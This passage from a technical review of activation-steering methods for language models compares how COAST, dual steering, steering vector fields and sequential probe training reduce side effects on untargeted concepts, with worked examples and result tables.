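Bhandari and colleagues also warn that orthogonalisation makes the text less fluent. On a five-point scale, fluency ratings for extraversion fell from 4.9 to 3.8 when steering up and from 4.3 to 3.6 when steering down. The drop may partly reflect a difference between two experiments, because the baseline ratings come from the earlier study and methods that left much of the overlap in place had similar losses on openness. Pan and colleagues compared corrected and uncorrected vectors directly and found no loss of fluency (4.00 and 3.98).

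### Setting a level instead of adding a vector

In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) report larger reductions with a method that combines new coordinates with a different way of steering. Ordinary steering adds the same amount to every activation, while their method sets each activation to a chosen level along the steering vector. If that level is 3, the method adds 2 to an activation at 1 and subtracts 1 from an activation at 4. This is not a fixed correction, because the amount depends on the activation, but the results help separate the coordinates' contribution.

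When two steering vectors overlap, setting the level of the second trait disturbs the level of the first. Ogasawara and colleagues avoid this by writing each activation as x_A·v_A + x_B·v_B plus a remainder, and setting x_A and x_B separately. They call this orthogonalisation, but it keeps the same steering vectors and only changes the readouts from projections to dual vectors. It follows from their formula that adding one unit to x_A adds v_A, as in ordinary steering, so switching to the new coordinates does not by itself change the generated text.

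The experiments used pairs of traits, such as seeking power, coordinating with other AI systems and seeking wealth, in Llama-2-7B chat, with the logit difference between two answers as the readout. They varied the strength of the second trait and measured the standard deviation of the first trait's score, which would be zero if the second trait had no influence. The table gives averages for strongly overlapping pairs (cosines of 0.62 to 0.87) and the value for wealth-seeking when the second trait was myopia (a preference for short-term rewards), where the cosine was only 0.03.

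| | Strong overlap | Wealth and myopia |
|---|---|---|
| Adding vectors | 1.51 | 0.57 |
| Setting levels, measured trait first | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| Setting levels, measured trait last | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Setting levels in the new coordinates | 0.83 | 0.22 |

The full method reduced the influence of the second trait by 45% for the overlapping pairs and by 61% for wealth and myopia, which had almost no overlap to correct. Most of the improvement must therefore come from setting levels. The new coordinates make the order of the two traits irrelevant, which is useful for controlling both, but they perform no better than the average of the two orders.

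Ogasawara and colleagues open with the example of a chatbot that should be warm without being sycophantic. Steering against sycophancy lowered the sycophancy score from 85 to 46 but also lowered warmth from 61.5 to 26.5. Adding the warmth vector raised warmth only to 30, while the full method raised it to 43, recovering about half of the loss. Sycophancy was 51.5 in both cases. They also report a warmth score of 42 for plain addition in the new coordinates, which their formula does not explain, so their implementation presumably changes the steering strengths too.

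### Comparisons at equal target effect

None of these studies tuned the strength of each method until the target effects were equal. Without this step, a correction can look selective because it steers more weakly, or effective because it steers more strongly. Pan and colleagues say their two conditions differ only in the change from w to G⁻¹w. If so, the corrected vectors in the 3B model were 1.3 to 2.2 times as long as the uncorrected ones at the same nominal strength.

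Their test of different strengths allows a rough comparison after the fact. It used 20 questions and the same 3B model.

| | Strength | Target rate | Off-target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 15 | 71.2% | 64.6% |
| Uncorrected | 35 | 71.9% | 64.8% |
| Corrected | 20 | 74.4% | 61.0% |
| Uncorrected | 45 | 74.4% | 62.7% |

At equal target rates, the correction lowered the off-target rate by less than two points. At strengths 35 and 45, the corrected vectors reached a target rate of 80% with off-target rates of 55% and 47%, but no uncorrected setting reached 80%, so these results can't be compared at equal target rates. The sample was also only 20 questions. Pan and colleagues say a swing of 10 points between neighbouring strengths is within the noise, and on these questions the uncorrected vectors had an off-target rate of 64% at the strength that gave 49% on the full set.

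The personality study happens to come closer to a fair comparison because the average target effects were almost the same before and after symmetric orthogonalisation. Its results suggest that a fixed correction removes roughly a tenth of the largest side effects. A better estimate would require using the same judge and prompts for every method, choosing steering strengths that give equal target effects, and counting decreases as well as increases in the other concepts.

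## Do trained or input-dependent corrections remove more?

A fixed linear correction cannot remove side effects that cancel out on average. Suppose steering concept A raises the readout of concept B by 0.4 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 0.4 on the other half. The average effect is zero, so the cross-effect matrix records no effect on B, even though B's readout changes on every prompt. Adding a fixed amount of B's vector, which shifts the readout by c on every prompt, turns these changes into c + 0.4 and c − 0.4 and raises their mean square from 0.16 to 0.16 + c². A correction computed from each activation could reverse the change on each half, if the activations in the two halves differ detectably.

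Four recent methods go beyond a fixed linear correction. COAST, dual steering and steering vector fields compute a new edit for each activation. Sequential Adaptive Steering trains its vectors but then applies the same ones to every input. Each method did better than ordinary steering in the paper that introduced it, but most of those tests measured the target concept or general ability. It is still unknown whether any of these methods removes more of the off-target effects than a fixed correction does.

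### COAST: the cheapest edit that reaches a set alignment

Many different edits can align an activation with a steering vector to the same degree. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, look for the one that changes other concepts least. They scale the activation h and the steering vector d to length one, and choose a new activation x, also of length one, whose inner product with d equals a set value α. If f is the direction of another concept, the edit changes the projection on f by f·(x − h). Averaged over all the other concepts, the squared change is

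(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h),

where Σ is the average of ffᵀ. COAST picks the x that makes this cost smallest.

Nobody can list every direction a model uses, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ from ordinary activations, by averaging hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of web text. This penalizes edits most along directions in which ordinary activations are large. It therefore protects whatever is prominent in web text, and a behaviour that seldom appears there, such as disclosing uncertainty, may get little protection even if a user cares about it. The framework allows extra weight for chosen concepts, but the experiments did not use this option.

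For example, adding a third coordinate of zero to the two vectors from earlier sections gives v_A = (1, 0, 0) and v_B = (0.6, 0.8, 0). With h = (0, 0, 1) and α = 0.6, rotating h straight towards v_A gives (0.6, 0, 0.8), which raises the projection on v_B by 0.36. If B were the only other concept taken into account, COAST would give (0.6, −0.45, 0.66), which leaves that projection at zero. In the first two coordinates, this edit is 0.6 times (1, −0.75), the vector that the Gram inverse gives for A.

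COAST is closely related to a fixed correction. If COAST did not have to preserve the activation's length, the optimal edit would always be a multiple of the fixed vector Σ⁻¹d (assuming Σ is invertible), and only its strength would depend on the activation. The edit's direction varies between inputs only because COAST preserves length.

Nguyen and colleagues steered four chat models towards a behaviour that such models normally avoid. For off-target readouts, they used six general tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, with 100 questions each. The closest baseline was Slerp (spherical linear interpolation), which rotates the activation straight towards d, as in the first edit above. The table gives averages over the whole range of steering strengths, first for Slerp and then for COAST.

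| | Rate of target behaviour | Accuracy on six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% → 54.8% | 60.1% → 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% → 52.1% | 66.0% → 65.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% → 19.5% | 71.9% → 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% → 6.9% | 71.4% → 71.4% |

The accuracies differ by at most about 0.3 points, or roughly two questions in 600. COAST's most consistent gain was on school maths problems, where it scored 0.3 to 2.3 points higher in all four models. On TruthfulQA, which comes closest to measuring a named concept, the two methods scored within half a point of each other.

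The differences may be small partly because Nguyen and colleagues ran the search for only one step, starting from the Slerp result. They scaled Σ so that its largest eigenvalue was 1. The step removes less of the change along directions with smaller eigenvalues, and only about 0.6% of it where the eigenvalue is 0.01.

COAST was up to 20 points more accurate than plain addition at the same rate of target behaviour. Most of this advantage probably comes from preserving the activation's length, since Slerp also preserves it and scored almost the same as COAST.

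Nguyen and colleagues also found that the cost predicts accuracy in Qwen2.5-14B, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on every test. However, they compared settings with different steering strengths. Stronger steering moves the activation further and lowers accuracy, so almost any measure of distance would probably have correlated with accuracy about as well.

### Dual steering: holding other probabilities in place

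Dual steering deals with the coupling of token probabilities, in which one token gains or loses probability only because others changed. Park and colleagues apply it to the last activation, which determines these probabilities directly. Each token y has an output vector u_y, and the probabilities define an average output vector,

φ(h) = Σ P(y | h)·u_y,

where the sum runs over all tokens. Ordinary steering with a probe adds the probe's weight vector β to h. Dual steering adds β to φ(h) instead and finds the activation that produces the new average:

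1. Compute the token probabilities at the current h, and the covariance matrix C(h) of the output vectors under those probabilities.
2. Solve (C(h) + εI)s = β for s. The small number ε keeps the equation solvable when a few tokens hold nearly all the probability.
3. Move h a short distance along s, and repeat from step 1 until the target concept is strong enough.

This works because a small move s changes φ(h) by about C(h)s.

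Suppose a model has only three tokens, "father", "mother" and "friend", with probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%. Their output vectors are (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and β = (1, 0). If we steer until "mother" is as likely as "father", ordinary steering gives 26%, 26% and 47%, so "friend" gains 7 points. Dual steering gives 30%, 30% and 40%. If we continue until "mother" is five times as likely as "father", ordinary steering returns "friend" to 40% without any correction. The required correction therefore grows and then disappears, so no fixed change to β could match it at every strength.

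Park and colleagues prove that, among all activations with a given probe score, dual steering finds the one whose token probabilities diverge least from the original ones. If the probe is perfect and those probabilities split cleanly into a part for the target concept and a part for everything else, dual steering also changes everything else as little as possible. In practice, dual steering usually expressed the target concept less strongly than ordinary texts with the same probe score.

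The experiments covered verb forms and translation into French in Gemma-3-4B, and colours, shapes and objects in MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions to images. Park and colleagues plotted three off-target measures against the probability of the target concept, so they compared the methods at equal target effect:

- the total probability of the word pairs that differ in the target concept, such as "father" and "mother", which should stay constant
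- the divergence between the off-target probabilities before and after steering, counting each pair as one item
- the change in the ranking of those items.

Dual steering did better on all three than adding the same probe directly. The results are reported as curves rather than summary figures, so the size of the improvement is hard to state. In an image search steered from "cat" to "dog", ordinary steering made a picture with both animals the top result midway. Dual steering moved probability from cat pictures to the matching dog pictures, for example from a cat with a bicycle to a dog with a bicycle.

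The advantage was less clear when β was a difference between mean activations, the most common kind of steering vector. In that case, ordinary steering also kept the pair totals and the divergence fairly stable for several concepts, although the ranking could still change a lot.

These readouts are more specific than a knowledge test, because they would change if the bicycle disappeared. But they combine everything except the target concept into one number, so they cannot show which of the other concepts shifted. They also measure a single output distribution, such as that of the next token, after an edit at the last layer. Most steering is applied in middle layers, which Park and colleagues leave to future work, and affects whole replies.

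### Steering vector fields: a new direction at each activation

A fixed vector assumes that the same direction strengthens a concept everywhere. Li, Li and Huang (2026), in *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*, drop this assumption. They train a small neural network f to give an activation a positive score if the text shows the target concept and a negative score if it doesn't. They then steer along the gradient of f, the direction in which the score rises fastest from the current activation:

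h' = h + a∇f(h).

Because f is nonlinear, its gradient, and therefore the steering direction, can differ between prompts and change as the model writes. If f were linear, the gradient would be the same everywhere and this would be ordinary steering. Li and colleagues also map the activations of several layers into one shared space, so one score function supplies the directions for all those layers.

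They first checked whether adapting to the input helps, using a simpler method that moves each activation towards the average of its 64 nearest neighbours among texts with the target trait. With shifts of equal length, this method raised accuracy more than a fixed vector did for two traits, but it had no effect on narcissism.

To test the full method, they used multiple-choice questions about seven traits, such as wealth-seeking, and tuned each method's settings separately. They counted how often steering moved the logit difference towards the intended answer. In Llama-2-7B chat, a fixed difference-of-means vector did so on 53.5% of questions and the vector field on 82.2%. In Qwen3-14B, the figures were 50.7% and 80.1%. For some traits, the fixed vector moved the logit difference in opposite directions on different questions. This is the same pattern as in the opening example, but here it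 occurs for the target concept itself.

Adapting the direction to the input seems to explain only a small part of this gain. Li and colleagues tested a single-layer version on four of the traits in Llama-2-7B chat. On average, 57% of questions moved the right way with a fixed vector, 62% with the single-layer field and 83% with the full method. Fixed vectors at the same layers as the full method also reached only 57%, so most of the improvement came from coordinating the layers through the shared space.

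These experiments come closest to measuring effects between concepts when Li and colleagues steer towards two traits at once. They combine the two score functions into a smooth minimum, so the gradient favours whichever trait currently scores lower. The table gives the accuracy on each trait when they steered towards it alone and towards both together. For the fixed vectors, the "alone" figures cover the single-layer and multi-layer versions.

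| | Alone | Together |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth-seeking, fixed vectors | 64–65% | 53% |
| Wealth-seeking, vector field | 87% | 77% |
| Interest in science, fixed vectors | 78–80% | 50% |
| Interest in science, vector field | 96% | 74% |

The vector field kept both traits well above the 50% expected from guessing, but the traits still interfered with each other. Adding wealth-seeking lowered interest in science by 22 points with the field, compared with 28 to 30 points with fixed vectors. RED, a fine-tuning method that edits activations, did almost as well as the field when both traits were active, averaging 75.2% against the field's 75.8%.

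Li and colleagues also asked 100 unrelated factual questions and had a judge check the answers for wealth or power content that did not belong. The judge found none with the vector field. BiPO, which trains one fixed vector on preferred and rejected answers, introduced such content into 15–24% of answers at a moderate strength and 69–82% at a higher one. The vector field thus kept the target concept out of these answers, but the test did not measure whether steering changed other concepts. It also did not include difference-of-means vectors or compare the methods at equal effect on the target concept.

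The same approach could protect a second concept by training score functions for both A and B and, at each activation, subtracting from A's gradient its component along B's gradient. This input-dependent version of projection could handle the opening example if B's score function reflected what later layers do with the activation.

### Sequential Adaptive Steering: training on steered activations

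When a user steers several traits at different layers, the early vectors change the activations that the later ones act on. A vector built only from unsteered text may then no longer fit. Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, therefore train the vectors one after another:

1. Train a linear probe for the first trait and use its weights as the steering vector.
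2. Steer with this vector at random strengths, and record the activations at the layer chosen for the second trait. Add unsteered activations to the set.
3. Train the probe for the second trait on this mixture.
4. Continue with the remaining traits, each time steering with all the earlier vectors.

The random shifts act as noise, so the second probe gives their direction little weight. Suppose the average activations of texts high and low in the second trait differ by (0.6, 0.8), and activations have a variance of 1 in both directions. The best linear classifier then points along (0.6, 0.8). If steering the first trait adds a variance of 9 along (1, 0), the best classifier points along (0.06, 0.8), and its cosine with (1, 0) falls from 0.6 to 0.07.

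Unlike the Gram inverse, this procedure accounts for the layers between the two vectors, because the second probe learns from activations that have passed through them. But it protects in only one direction. The first vector stays unchanged, so steering with it can still change the second trait. The vectors are also fixed after training, so they cannot remove side effects that cancel across prompts.

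Hoppe and colleagues tried to raise extraversion and neuroticism and lower agreeableness in Llama-3-8B at the same time. GPT-4 scored the model's written answers to a 44-item questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Unsteered | Vectors trained independently | Vectors trained in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion (to raise) | 3.50 | 3.62 | 4.20 |
| Neuroticism (to raise) | 2.88 | 3.10 | 4.10 |
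| Agreeableness (to lower) | 4.00 | 3.61 | 2.62 |
| Perplexity | 9.95 | 27.16 | 14.54 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

Sequential training produced larger changes in all three traits with much less damage to the text. Perplexity still rose by 46%, more than twice the increase that Ong and colleagues allowed. Steering at random layers instead gave about the same perplexity (14.79), but it hardly changed neuroticism and slightly lowered extraversion.

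Openness and conscientiousness were supposed to stay neutral, so they should be the off-target readouts here. Hoppe and colleagues describe interference between traits as minimal, based on a plot of all five. The plot omits the independently trained vectors because they made the text incoherent, so it cannot show how much sequential training reduced the side effects. The improvement in the table is therefore in controlling several target traits together.

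### What a fair comparison would need

The main experiments in these four papers do not compare any of the methods with a fixed linear correction. The baselines are mostly uncorrected steering, other trained methods and, for COAST, rotation. COAST's gains are in general ability, while those of the vector fields and sequential training are mainly in control of the target concepts. Only the dual steering experiments directly measure off-target change at equal target effect.

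Suitable fixed baselines would be easy to build. For COAST, the baseline would be the vector Σ⁻¹d. For dual steering, one could replace C(h) with a single covariance matrix for the whole vocabulary, which gives the correction implied by the causal inner product. Park and colleagues discuss that approach and object that it controls differences between logits, not probabilities, but they did not test it. One could also apply ordinary sequential orthogonalisation to Hoppe and colleagues' independently trained vectors, and replace the vector field with its average gradient over many prompts.

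The comparison would also have to measure off-target effects separately for each prompt, because an average across prompts would miss the changes in the opening example. One could measure the change twice for each prompt, with independent sets of replies, and multiply the two results so that random variation between replies doesn't count as an effect. Random errors would then cancel on average, while the product in the opening example would average 0.16.
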